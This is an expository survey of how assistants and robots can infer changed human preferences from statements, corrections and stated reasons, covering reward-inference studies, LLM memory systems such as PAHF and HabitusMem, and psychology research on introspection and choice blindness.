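People who change their minds often say so. "I've gone off coffee" is more direct evidence of a changed preference than a week of tea orders, and saying it takes almost no effort. But the listener still has to work out what the words mean, how widely they apply and how long they will hold. Corrections, such as sending back a drink or pushing a robot's arm aside, need the same interpretation, with fewer words to go on, or none.

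### Literal and pragmatic readings

The reward-rational formula treats a sentence as a choice among the things the speaker could have said. A literal reader asks only which preferences are compatible with the words, while a pragmatic reader also asks why the speaker chose them over others.

Suppose a regular coffee drinker asks for tea one day, and that five in six such requests are passing whims while one in six marks a lasting change. Suppose also that a person with a whim says "A tea, please" 98% of the time and "I've switched to tea" 2% of the time, while a person whose preference has changed says the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. The literal meaning of "A tea, please" fits both explanations equally well, so it leaves the probability of a lasting change at 17%. A pragmatic reading lowers the probability to 11%, because someone who had switched might well have mentioned it.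 "I've switched to tea" raises it to 80%.

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, tested this kind of reasoning on flight bookings. Their example is a traveler who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight also happens to be expensive. The choice alone might suggest a taste for expensive flights. But the traveler said "the JetBlue flight" and not "the expensive flight", which suggests that the airline was what mattered. Their model assumes that speakers do two things at once, picking out an option and describing what they like:

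P(sentence | reward) = α·P(sentence picks out the best option) + (1 − α)·P(sentence describes the reward).

Here α, which they set to 0.5, is the weight on the immediate task.

Lin and colleagues collected data by pairing up online workers. One played a customer with assigned preferences over eight flight features, and the other played an assistant who had to book the right flight from sets of three, over up to six rounds. The pairs produced 2,568 messages in 813 games. The researchers then gave the messages to their model and measured how often the inferred preferences correctly predicted the best of three flights in new sets, where guessing would be right a third of the time. The full model was right 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a version that used only the flight each message referred to and 57.8% for a version that used only the description of preferences.

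The wording of messages helped most when the model had seen few of them. Later, the flights themselves helped more, because people kept mentioning the same one or two features, while each new flight also gave evidence about features they never mentioned. The test used the 91 games in which the pairs communicated best, so the figures would probably be lower for ordinary conversation.

In an earlier study, *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), Sumers, Ho and colleagues let people say whatever they liked. A teacher watched a learner steer a robot around a screen to collect colored shapes. Only the teacher could see what each shape was worth, and after each of ten levels the teacher sent chat messages. Teachers gave praise or criticism on most levels ("Good job"), descriptions on about a third ("The light-blue squares are high valued"), and remarks about what the learner should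 have done on only 6% ("Top left would have been better").

The researchers' program estimates how positive each message is and which features it concerns. It links praise to the shapes the robot has just collected, a remark about the top left to the shapes there, and a description to the features it names. It then looks for feature values that would explain how positive all the messages are, much as a regression does.

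The pragmatic version adds two rules of thumb to the literal one. It treats a bare mention, such as "pink circles", as approval, and it lowers its estimate for every feature the teacher leaves out, assuming that people mention what matters. When 148 new participants taught the programs live, the literal version averaged 34.7% of the maximum score and the pragmatic version 42.8%. Human learners had scored 44.3%, with some help from a running score that the programs did not see.

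The rule about omitted features would be risky for an assistant that serves someone for years. A user who stops mentioning coffee may no longer want it, or may be getting it every morning without having to ask.

The results of both studies show that a listener learns more by considering how a speaker chose their words. But because the researchers assigned fixed preferences, the results don't show how well people know what they want. A β calibrated on assigned goals has the same limitation.

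### Instructions and descriptions

The instruction "Bring me the tea" names an action, while the description "I like hot drinks without much caffeine" identifies what is good or bad. An instruction is useless when the option it names is missing, but the description of hot drinks still applies in a café that has no tea.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, worked out when a helpful speaker should use each. Their setting is mushroom picking. Nine kinds of mushroom differ in color and pattern, each color and pattern adds to or subtracts from a mushroom's value, and any patch contains three kinds. The speaker sees the tourist's first patch but not later ones. If the tourist will visit H patches in all, a sentence is worth

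U = (1/H)·(value in this patch) + (1 − 1/H)·(average value in other patches).

They call H the speaker's horizon. At H = 1, the best advice is to name the best mushroom in view. As H grows, explaining which colors and patterns are good becomes more useful, even if no mushroom in the first patch has the feature described.

People behave roughly this way. In one experiment, 99 participants each advised 28 tourists by choosing sentences from menus. They favored instructions for tourists who would visit one patch and descriptions for those who would visit two or four, and 96 of the 99 used both kinds of sentence.

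This pattern lets a listener infer the speaker's horizon from the form of a sentence. An instruction suggests that the speaker was thinking about the present occasion, and a description suggests that they were thinking about later ones. A pragmatic listener that inferred the horizon and the preferences together earned 0.94 per choice in new patches, compared with 0.79 for a literal listener. Listeners that assumed one fixed horizon for everyone earned 0.83 and 0.91. Inferring the horizon did slightly better than knowing the true number of patches (0.93), because participants did not follow the theory exactly.

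The speaker's horizon, or how far ahead they are looking, matters a great deal in judging whether a preference has changed. A listener who takes "the tea, please" as advice for all future mornings will mistake a whim for a lasting change. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, simulated this mistake with speakers who were thinking only of the patch in front of them. Pragmatic listeners that assumed a longer horizon generalized too far and did worse than a listener that took the words literally. Pragmatic reading therefore helps only if the listener has a fair idea of the speaker's horizon.

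### What a statement of change can carry

A statement can give the direction of a change, its scope and its duration, none of which a single choice reveals.

If someone who used to choose coffee now chooses tea, and the choice was not a slip, the reward of tea has risen relative to that of coffee. This could be because tea has become more attractive or because coffee has become less so. If the person says "I've gone off coffee", we know it is the second. The difference matters when a third drink is available, because someone who has only gone off coffee may prefer juice to tea, while someone who has come to love tea probably will not.

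Scope and duration are easiest to see side by side:

| What the person does or says | Where it applies | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Orders tea without comment | unknown | unknown |
| "Tea today, please" | unknown | today |
| "I'd rather have tea in meetings" | meetings | open-ended |
| "From now on, bring me tea" | everywhere, unless the person adds an exception | lasting |

An observer could learn when a preference applies by watching someone's choices through many meetings and quiet mornings, but could learn how long it lasts only by waiting. A statement like "I'd rather have tea" does not show how strong the preference is, and the trade-offs in people's choices are often better evidence of that.

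The studies above turned sentences into numerical weights. Assistants built on large language models in 2025 and 2026 mostly keep written notes about each user instead, and a language model reads the relevant notes before it answers or acts. Many systems store what the user said without recording whether it still holds. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that information by training a small language model to write notes with four fields: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, its scope, and its status (active, superseded or retracted). A note about an oat milk order might have the scope "this delivery only".

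The status field distinguishes three events that a single probability would merge. A factual correction changes the assistant's account of what happened, a change of preference means the user now wants something different, and a request to stop using some information restricts its use without making it false.

HabitusMem answered multiple-choice questions about what would suit a user better than five other memory systems did. It scored 53.7% with one language model as the assistant and 48.4% with another, both almost 5 percentage points ahead of the best alternative. The first model scored 56.9% when it could read the whole history, which was about 60 times as long as the notes.

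Most of the gain, though, came from learning to select notes relevant to the current request, and little came from tracking change. When Lu and colleagues retrained the system without the scope, status and evidence fields, accuracy fell by only 1.3 and 1.9 points. Omitting the training examples on revising old notes raised accuracy slightly with one assistant and lowered it slightly with the other. Lu and colleagues also say the system still handles retracted preferences imperfectly.

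These notes involve no β or posterior probability, so they can hold any scope or duration that a sentence can express. But this also means nothing in the system calculates how much one remark should count against fifty earlier orders, so that judgment is left to the language model that writes or reads the notes.

### Physical corrections and missing hypotheses

Unlike other statements, a correction responds to something an assistant has just done, and it may be verbal or physical. Robots have traditionally treated a push from a person as a disturbance to resist or absorb, and have returned to their planned motion once the person lets go. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) instead treat the push as evidence about what the person wants, reasoning that people usually intervene because the robot is doing the task wrong.

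The calculation has three steps. The robot has a planned path and a weight for each feature of a path, such as how high it carries a cup above the table. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends the planned path in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path the person would have liked. It then adjusts its weights:

new weights = old weights − α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path).

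The weights are costs, and α sets the size of the step. If the push brings the cup closer to the table, the difference in height is negative, so the cost of height goes up and the robot plans a lower path. Later pushes can undo the effect of earlier ones, so a robot with this rule can follow a changed preference without being told about it, but it can just as easily learn from an accidental push. People who push a robot arm down often nudge it sideways too, and Losey and colleagues modify their method to reduce unintended learning from such nudges.

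Sometimes a push makes no sense under any weights the robot can consider. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied this case in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Suppose the person wants the cup upright, but the robot's list of features includes only height. The robot will interpret every twist of the cup as an imprecise correction to its height. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β along with the weights. As in the commuter example, doubling the weights and halving β would leave every prediction the same, so they fix the overall size of the weights to make values of β comparable.

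They first show what happens when a person guides the arm through a whole movement. The robot's model includes only speed, height above the table and distance from a laptop. From a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup low, the robot infers the right weights and a high β. From a real person's shakier demonstration, it infers the same weights and a somewhat lower β. When a perfect demonstration keeps the cup away from the person's body, which the model doesn't include, the robot spreads its belief over all the weights and infers the lowest β on its scale. It therefore treats the behavior as random, even though the demonstrator made no errors.

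For pushes, the robot needs an estimate within moments, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. They compare the size of the push, |u|, with the size of the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, |u*|:

estimated β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the cost of effort. Take k = 2 and λ = 1. If someone pushes the arm down with a force of 1.1 when 1.0 would have been enough, the estimate is about 4.8. If someone uses a force of 3 to turn the cup upright and happens to lower it by an amount that needed a force of only 1, the estimate is about 0.13. The robot translates this number into a probability that its features explain the push, which the researchers calibrated in sessions where they had told people what to correct. It then scales its learning by that probability.

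In the upright-cup example, a robot with a fixed β learned a false preference about height and moved back and forth. The robot that estimated β left its weight on height almost unchanged, so it avoided learning a false preference, but it still did not learn to keep the cup upright.

A low apparent β can therefore mean either that the person is careless or that the analyst has left out the hypothesis that would explain their choices. The missing hypothesis is often preference change. For example, a commuter who has switched from train to car looks indifferent if the analyst assumes a fixed reward. Ten coffees on weekday mornings and ten teas on Sunday afternoons also look random until the analyst allows for context. Before calling a person careless, an analyst should check whether the supposed errors follow a pattern. Careless errors should be scattered, whereas a missing hypothesis tends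 to produce the same "errors" at the same times or in the same situations.

Bobu and colleagues point out that the check can fail in the other direction. A robot with many features to choose from can usually explain any one push fairly well, so it may mistake a missing hypothesis for slight noise. It would need a larger and more varied set of corrections to detect that no single explanation fits them all.

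Bobu and colleagues mention that the robot could discard a correction it cannot explain, or stop and ask about it. Discarding the correction protects against slips but also means ignoring someone who has begun to care about something new. If the robot asks, a reply such as "Keep the cup upright" could supply the missing feature, which repeated pushes cannot do while the robot has no way to represent it.

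### Personalized Agents from Human Feedback

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, combine questions and corrections in one system for assistants based on language models. They call it Personalized Agents from Human Feedback, or PAHF. It handles each request in three steps:

1. The assistant searches its notes on the user. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, it asks a question, and it records the answer before acting.
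2. It acts on the request, the notes and any answer.
3. If the result is wrong, the user corrects it, and the assistant revises its notes.

In their example, Kate asks for her favorite drink on the first day. The assistant has no notes, so it asks what that is and learns that it is Coke. On the second day she is sleepy, the assistant brings Coke, and she explains that she prefers tea when sleepy. On the third day she is sleepy again and the assistant brings tea, but she now prefers coffee. The assistant doesn't ask on the second and third days because it has a note that seems to answer the question.

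Liang and colleagues prove that each channel does something the other cannot. They consider T requests, during which the user's preferences change at most K times. A request is ambiguous if even the best guess from the available information has at least a fixed chance ε₀ of being wrong, and γ is the share of ambiguous requests.

Their first proposition is that, if no request is ambiguous, an assistant that never learns from corrections makes errors in proportion to T, while one that updates after the first error following each change makes at most K errors. To prove the first half, they imagine one change from option 0 to option 1 at a random time. The requests look the same before and after the change, so the behavior of an assistant that never learns from corrections cannot depend on when it happened. Whatever that assistant does, it will be wrong on at least about a quarter of the requests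 on average. That is at least about 50 errors in 200 requests, compared with at most one for an assistant that learns from a correction.

The proof assumes that the assistant never asks a question, because its notes seem to leave no doubt. But an assistant that knew a change could come at any time would be close to 50% unsure by the middle of the sequence, so those requests would be ambiguous by the paper's definition. Asking a question at that point would reveal the change. The proposition therefore shows that corrections are necessary for an assistant that asks only when its notes contain nothing relevant. An assistant that checked old notes from time to time could also discover changes, but it would have to ask more questions.

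Their second proposition covers asking questions when preferences are fixed. Without questions, the assistant makes at least ε₀γT errors on average. If it can ask k questions per ambiguous request, each with m possible answers, and each answer cuts the probability of acting wrongly to at most 1/m of what it was, the expected number of errors is at most γT/mᵏ. For example, if 60 of 200 requests are ambiguous and each question has four possible answers, asking one question per ambiguous request limits expected errors to 15, and asking two limits them to about 4. Together, the two results imply that an assistant that asks questions and learns from corrections makes on the order of K + γT/mᵏ errors.

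To test the system, Liang and colleagues used language models to play the users. In a household setting, 40 simulated users asked a robot to fetch or put away objects. In a shopping setting, 20 simulated users wanted products that met their requirements on every feature. The assistants first learned each user's preferences and then took a test with no feedback. Next the researchers changed the preferences, let the assistants interact with the users again, and gave them a second test. These are the shares of test tasks that each assistant got right, with the language model GPT-4o in both roles:

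| Assistant | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household setting, the assistant that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an assistant with no memory. Its notes recorded the old preferences as certain, so it stopped asking and kept acting on them. In the shopping setting, however, the same kind of assistant improved from 34.4% to 56.0%. Products there have several features, and the notes may often have left one unspecified, which would have kept the assistant asking.

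Using both questions and corrections was clearly better than using corrections alone in the shopping setting. In the household setting after the change, the difference was half a percentage point, well within the margin of error. Questions helped mainly by reducing early mistakes, while the assistant was still learning about the user.

The simulated users made learning from corrections easy. In the household examples that Liang and colleagues give, a user whose preference has changed says they used to prefer herbal tea but now prefer coffee. In the shopping setting, a program identified which feature was wrong. The experiment therefore tests whether an assistant can revise its notes when a user reports a change clearly and truthfully, not whether it can tell a changed preference from a whim or a slip.

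### Updating after the first error

The limit of K errors depends on the assumption that every correction identifies what the user will want until the next real change. Liang and colleagues state this assumption and list mistaken and inconsistent feedback as a limitation.

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a drink 200 times, and the user's settled preference between two drinks changes twice. On a random 5% of the occasions, the user has a passing whim for the other drink and corrects the assistant by naming it. An assistant that updates after the first error will then make about ten false updates. Each one usually causes a further error, because the assistant brings the whim drink the next time and has to switch back. In total it makes about 21 errors, although the proposition seemed to imply only two. The proposition still holds if we count every whim as two changes of preference, one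 to the other drink and one back, but then K is about 22. When this assistant records a departure from the settled preference, it is right only about one time in six.

The obvious remedy is to wait for a second correction in a row, or a third. The expected results over the 200 requests are:

| Corrections in a row before updating | False updates | Errors due to whims | Errors due to real changes | Total errors |
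|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| 3 | almost 0 | 10 | 6 | 16 |

Waiting for a second correction removes nearly all the false updates and about a third of the errors. After two corrections in a row, the probability of a real change is about 80%, the same as after the single sentence "I've switched to tea" in the earlier example. Waiting for a third correction does slightly more harm through delay than it prevents.

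Waiting for a second correction adds one error for each real change. With a whim rate of 5%, it also prevents about eight errors in 200 requests, so it reduces total errors as long as there are fewer than eight real changes in that span. This comparison counts all errors equally, but some are worse than others. Someone who has become a vegetarian should not have to send back two steaks, and if a request comes up only once a month, a second correction takes another month to arrive.

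The calculation also assumes that whims are independent. Suppose the ten tea days come in two spells of five because the user catches two colds. The assistant that updates at once makes two errors per spell, one when it begins and one when it ends, and six in all. The assistant that waits for a second correction makes four errors per spell and 12 in all, and it also records two lasting changes that never happened. The quick rule is better here for choosing tomorrow's drink, but both rules fail at deciding whether the user's preference has changed, because corrections on consecutive days during one cold share a single cause.

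Another remedy is to look at a whole run of corrections instead of counting them. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) does this for pushes on a robot by reasoning about how the corrections relate to one another. For conversation, *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) keeps two running averages of the style a user prefers, such as tone, length and formality. One covers a short recent window and the other moves slowly, so a large gap between them indicates a change. With a window of five requests, a single odd request moves the short average a fifth of the way to the new style, while a real change moves it all the way after five requests. This method therefore also takes time to detect a change, and it would still mistake the effects of a week-long cold for a changed preference.

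Words can do better, because they can show at once how long a preference will last. If the user always said "just today" or "from now on", the assistant would make about 12 errors: one for each whim, which it could not have foreseen, and one for each real change. PAHF can use some of this information, since its notes are in ordinary language and can record that Kate wants tea when she is sleepy. The prompts Liang and colleagues publish include one for detecting change, which has the model look for phrases such as "no longer" and treat a conditional preference as new information instead of a change. The false updates arise when the user says only "Tea, please". The assistant could then ask whether this is for today or for good, which in this example would mean about 12 questions over the 200 requests. Whether the questions are worth the interruption depends on how much harm an error does.

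An assistant can make false updates easier to undo by keeping the old preference on file, whatever update rule it follows. When PAHF receives information similar to an existing note, a language model rewrites that note, and the earlier version may be lost. HabitusMem instead marks the earlier preference as superseded and keeps it in the record. If it turns out that the user switched to tea only because of a cold, the assistant can go back to coffee without relearning how the user takes it.

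## Reasons people give for choosing differently

When a regular coffee drinker unexpectedly orders tea, the reason they give can help an assistant decide what to learn from the order. Quite different causes can lie behind it, and each calls for a different update:

| Reason for ordering tea | What has changed | Sensible update | What to expect if the reason is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm cutting down on caffeine" | a goal | lower the value of all drinks with caffeine | refuses cola, accepts decaf |
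| "The coffee here is instant now" | information | keep the taste for coffee, revise the facts about this café | orders coffee elsewhere |
| "I have a cold" | the situation | expect tea during colds | goes back to coffee when well |
| "I pressed the wrong button" | nothing | ignore the order | orders coffee next time |

Only the wish to cut down on caffeine is a preference change.

An analyst can ask whether a reason describes the cause of the choice, whether it predicts later behavior, and whether the person endorses it, meaning they would stand by it in future choices. The answers can differ, as when someone always orders the first drink on the menu, which happens to be tea. If they explain "I like tea", they are wrong about the cause, but the explanation will predict their orders well as long as tea stays first. If they instead say "I took it because it came first", they are right about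 the cause, but they probably wouldn't want an assistant to act on that reason.

### DRACULA: the same questions five months later

In *DRACULA*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) collected reasons from 19 computer scientists who used a deep research system, an AI agent that reads scientific papers and writes a report to answer a question. For each question, the system proposed eight ways of shaping the report, such as adding a section on datasets. The users ticked the suggestions they wanted and explained their decisions. They made 8,103 decisions over five weeks.

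The reasons often showed how far a decision should generalize. One user turned down code examples because the question was theoretical, so that user might still want code in other reports. In 19 cases, users rejected a suggestion because of the system's limitations, and without their reasons, these rejections would have looked like dislike.

Five months later, 18 of the users chose again on four of their questions. Balepur and colleagues measured agreement with the original selections by macro-F1, which averages the accuracy scores for ticked and unticked suggestions so that the more common answer does not dominate. Perfect agreement would score 1 and random guessing about 0.5. The users scored 0.672 overall, and individual scores ranged from 0.434 to 0.945. The language model GPT-5, which had seen each user's other selections, scored 0.664 on the same questions, so the users' later selections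 predicted their earlier ones about as well as the model did.

Some of the reasons explain why people chose differently. One user had wanted the report to interpret hallucinations, the false statements that language models make, as a certain kind of statistical mismatch. Five months later, the user rejected this because they were "interested in solutions, not new insights". Another had wanted a report on fall detection to start with definitions, which would suit the intended audience, but later rejected the definitions because they "already know what a fall is". Balepur and colleagues interpret the first case as a shift of intent and the second as a shift of audience, from people the user would share the report with to the user alone. The second user's preferences may not have changed, since a person can consistently want definitions for other readers and none for themselves.

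Unlike most people who explain a change, these users had no need to invent a story connecting their two selections, because each was explaining the current one and probably no longer remembered the earlier one. But two examples do not show how many of the changed selections had such a cause. No user answered the same question twice in one sitting, so the 0.672 combines real change with carelessness in unknown proportions.

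Balepur and colleagues also tested how well different information about a user predicts that user's selections. They asked each user to write five rules describing their ideal system, and had GPT-5 infer five rules from the user's past selections. GPT-5 then predicted new selections:

| Information given to GPT-5 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Five rules the user wrote | 0.603 |
| Past selections by all users | 0.614 |
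| Five rules GPT-5 inferred from the user's selections | 0.631 |
| The user's own past selections | 0.683 |
| The user's own past selections, with the reasons | 0.684 |

Each score has a standard error of about 0.02, so the gap between the two sets of rules could be chance. The order was the same with two other language models, though on the same test questions. With GPT-5, the gap appeared only on suggestions tailored to the user's own research papers, not on general ones. The advantage of the full selection history over the users' rules is clearer.

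The comparison is somewhat unfair to the users, because a rule such as "Introductions must follow academic paper structures" does not apply to most suggestions, whereas GPT-5 derived its rules from the same kind of decision it had to predict. But the users' rules also did poorly in a live test. Users accepted 74% of the new suggestions the system generated from these rules, compared with 86% of those based on their past selections and 82% of those based on the question alone. In the kidney-allocation study, people's accounts of their priorities also matched their choices imperfectly.

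Reasons could still be useful despite the result in the last row of the table. Most users' wants probably changed little over the original five weeks, and past selections are a good guide to stable wants even without reasons. Reasons should matter most after a change, when the old selections are misleading. The study did not test whether the reasons people gave for a new selection predicted how long it would last.

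### Nisbett and Wilson on explaining one's own behavior

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) is the classic case against trusting the reasons people give for their choices. They argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices, so when asked why they did something, they work out what would plausibly cause such behavior and report that, though it feels to them like looking inward.

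In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then named products. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the target answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. When asked directly, about a third accepted that the words had probably influenced them.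 These admissions were no more reliable, since for some target words nobody reported an influence, and for another the number of people who reported one was more than twice the number actually influenced.

An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows tested whether reasons contain anything that an outsider could not have guessed. Students read a job applicant's file and judged her on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview, and compared the students' judgments to find the actual effect of each detail. The students reported how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed the effects from a brief description of each detail. The numbers below are correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none:

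| Judgment | Students' reports and actual effects | Students' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Both the students and the outsiders were right about intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. The same standard applies to the reasons people give for choosing differently. An analyst who already expects people to drink less coffee in hot weather learns little when someone says they drank less "because it's hot".

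People may also fail to notice that their preference has changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman, who asked high school students for their views on busing children between schools to achieve racial integration. One or two weeks later, groups of three students who agreed with each other discussed the subject with a fourth, who was secretly working for the researchers and argued the opposite side. Most of the students who had supported busing came to oppose it. When the researchers then asked for their original opinions, and warned that they would check the answers, these students on average remembered having opposed busing all along. A control group recalled its original views accurately. None of the students in the discussions reported that they had changed their mind as a result, so if asked whether their preferences had changed, they would sincerely have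 said no.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses in their evidence. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. An influence such as position may have been only one of several causes, so the reasons people gave could have been partly true. In the job-applicant experiment, each correlation was calculated from only five details, and the "actual effects" are differences between group averages, which may not hold for each individual.

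The paper also limits its claim to the processes behind a choice, as distinct from their contents. It accepts that people know more than observers do about what they are attending to, how they feel about something and what they intend. "I'd rather have tea now" reports a content, and it can be correct even if "the advertisement made me want tea", which is a theory about a process, is wrong.

### Defending choices that one did not make

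Group averages can show that many people's reasons must be wrong, but not whose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals whose reasons were wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

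Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and at most 26% when counting every swap they claimed in a later interview to have noticed. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps than people with two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

Most participants explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Some of their reasons could not have influenced the original choice, as when a person who had chosen a blonde woman praised the dark hair of the woman in the swapped picture. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, so people sometimes reported something true about it. Three raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the reasons people gave for choices they had made and for choices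 they had not. An analyst should therefore not trust a reason more because it is vivid or confident.

The effect also occurs with things other than faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, had supermarket shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the containers' contents, and asked the shoppers to sample their choice again and explain it. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Other research groups have found choice blindness for paintings and for objects that people judge by touch, and *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extends the method to investments and pensions.

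Repeated choices give some evidence, though not decisive, against the idea that people miss the swap because they had no real preference. In a later experiment by the same group, people chose the same face again 93% of the time when there had been no swap. But before choosing again, they had explained their choice and rated both faces, which may have strengthened a weak preference. In a second version without ratings, the figure was 83%.

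### When a mistaken report becomes a real preference

That later experiment tested whether a false belief about a choice affects later choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, had 40 people choose between faces, swapped three of the photographs they received, asked for explanations and ratings, and then presented every pair again without swaps. People repeated their original choice in 93.3% of the pairs that had not been swapped but only 56.6% of those that had. They repeated it 82.5% of the time when they had noticed the swap and 43.8% when they had not. When they later rated each face on its own, they also gave the originally rejected faces higher ratings if a swap had occurred.

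The 43.8% figure probably overstates the effect of the false belief, because people with weak preferences may be less likely to notice a swap and more likely to change their minds anyway. The 56.6% figure avoids this problem, since it includes all the swaps and the experimenters chose which pairs to swap.

Looking at the rejected face for longer might have made it more attractive. To test this, Johansson and colleagues gave 20 other people a photograph to look at for ten seconds, without hiding which face it was. When people were given the face they had rejected, they repeated their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% after a swap in a parallel group. Participants might also have noticed the swaps and played along to please the experimenters, but the researchers reply that the change was much smaller when people admitted noticing. In related work, people's pupils dilated, a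 sign of surprise, only when they reported a swap.

Earlier experiments on how choosing affects liking could mistake noisy ratings for changed preferences. In the usual design, people rated some items, chose between two with similar ratings, and rated everything again. The chosen item's rating tended to rise and the rejected one's to fall. Chen and Risen showed that this can happen without any change in preference. Suppose someone likes painting A slightly more than painting B, but an error in the first ratings makes the two look equal. The person will then probably choose A and rate it higher the second time, because both responses reflect the same underlying preference. When Chen and Risen moved the choice after both sets of ratings, the same pattern appeared, although the choice could not have caused it.

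Swapping the outcome removes this flaw, because the experimenter decides which option people believe they chose. So does a "blind" choice between options that people can't see. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains that a blind choice reveals nothing about prior preferences and so cannot produce the false pattern. Blind choices raise people's liking for the item they supposedly chose. In one experiment reported in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, this happened only when people thought they had made the choice themselves, not when they thought a computer had made it. Believing that one chose something seems to matter more than the act of choosing.

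Political opinions can shift in the same way. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments in which people's views changed after they received false feedback about their earlier answers. In a related experiment, reported in *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, the change was still present about a week later and was largest among people who had been free to explain the false answers at length. Explaining a position may therefore help people adopt it.

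It is less clear that all of this is a change in what people want. *The right face at the wrong place* suggests that people may be trying to be consistent by repeating choices they believe they made. It also lists the possibilities that people remember an item better if they believe they chose it, and that they learn from the false feedback. The higher ratings for faces shown singly are some evidence against consistency as the only explanation, but people could have remembered which faces they had supposedly chosen.

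If the preferences do change, noise may be one cause of preference change. Johansson and colleagues point out that someone who prefers A may choose B through random variation, conclude that they must like B, and come to prefer it. An analyst who sees the unusual choice and asks for a reason could encourage this. So could an assistant that has recorded a user's preference incorrectly. If users press the wrong button and the assistant asks "Why have you switched to tea?", some will explain the switch, and a few may start to like tea.

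### When people's reports are accurate

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied to Nisbett and Wilson with a theory of which reports to trust. At any moment, a person attends to a few pieces of information, which are held in short-term memory and can be reported accurately. Once attention moves on, some of this information passes into long-term memory, and people later recall it incompletely and sometimes confuse it with something similar. Other information never enters short-term memory, either because the process that uses it is automatic, like recognizing a face, or because the person did not attend to it. People asked about such information have to infer an answer, and Ericsson and Simon attribute the inaccurate reports in earlier studies to these inferences.

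The theory ranks ways of asking:

- Reports made during a task are better than reports made afterwards, and a report right after a short task is better than one after a long series.
- "What were you thinking just then?" is better than "How do you usually decide?", because the general question invites people to describe how one ought to decide.
- An open question is better than a leading one. If someone mentions price unprompted, they probably considered it. If they say "yes" when asked whether they considered the price, they may just be agreeing.
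- Asking people to say what they are thinking is better than asking them to explain it, because an explanation makes them attend to things they would otherwise have ignored and may alter the decision.

Ericsson and Simon also reinterpret a 1931 experiment by Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Many found the solution, swinging one cord like a pendulum, only after Maier had casually set a cord in motion, yet fewer than a third mentioned this hint. Nisbett and Wilson took this as a failure of self-knowledge. Ericsson and Simon observe that everyone who described several steps remembered the hint, while the people who missed it described the solution as coming to them in a single step, and a step that passes quickly leaves little to report. When people attend to the basis of their decisions, their reports can be very accurate. In one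 learning experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people's accounts of the rule they had been using matched more than 90% of their responses.

By this standard, the five rules in *DRACULA* are weak evidence, since users had to generalize over weeks of decisions. The reasons they gave for single selections should be better evidence, and these were the ones that revealed the shifts in intent and audience.

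The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, and Ericsson and Simon accept that people often have to guess at causes. They still disagree about how much of an ordinary decision people attend to, which probably depends on the kind of change. Someone who gives up coffee on a doctor's advice has thought about it and can say so, but someone whose taste has shifted gradually over a year may have nothing to report and will offer a plausible guess. Stated reasons should therefore be more reliable for deliberate changes than for gradual ones, which are also harder to detect from choices.

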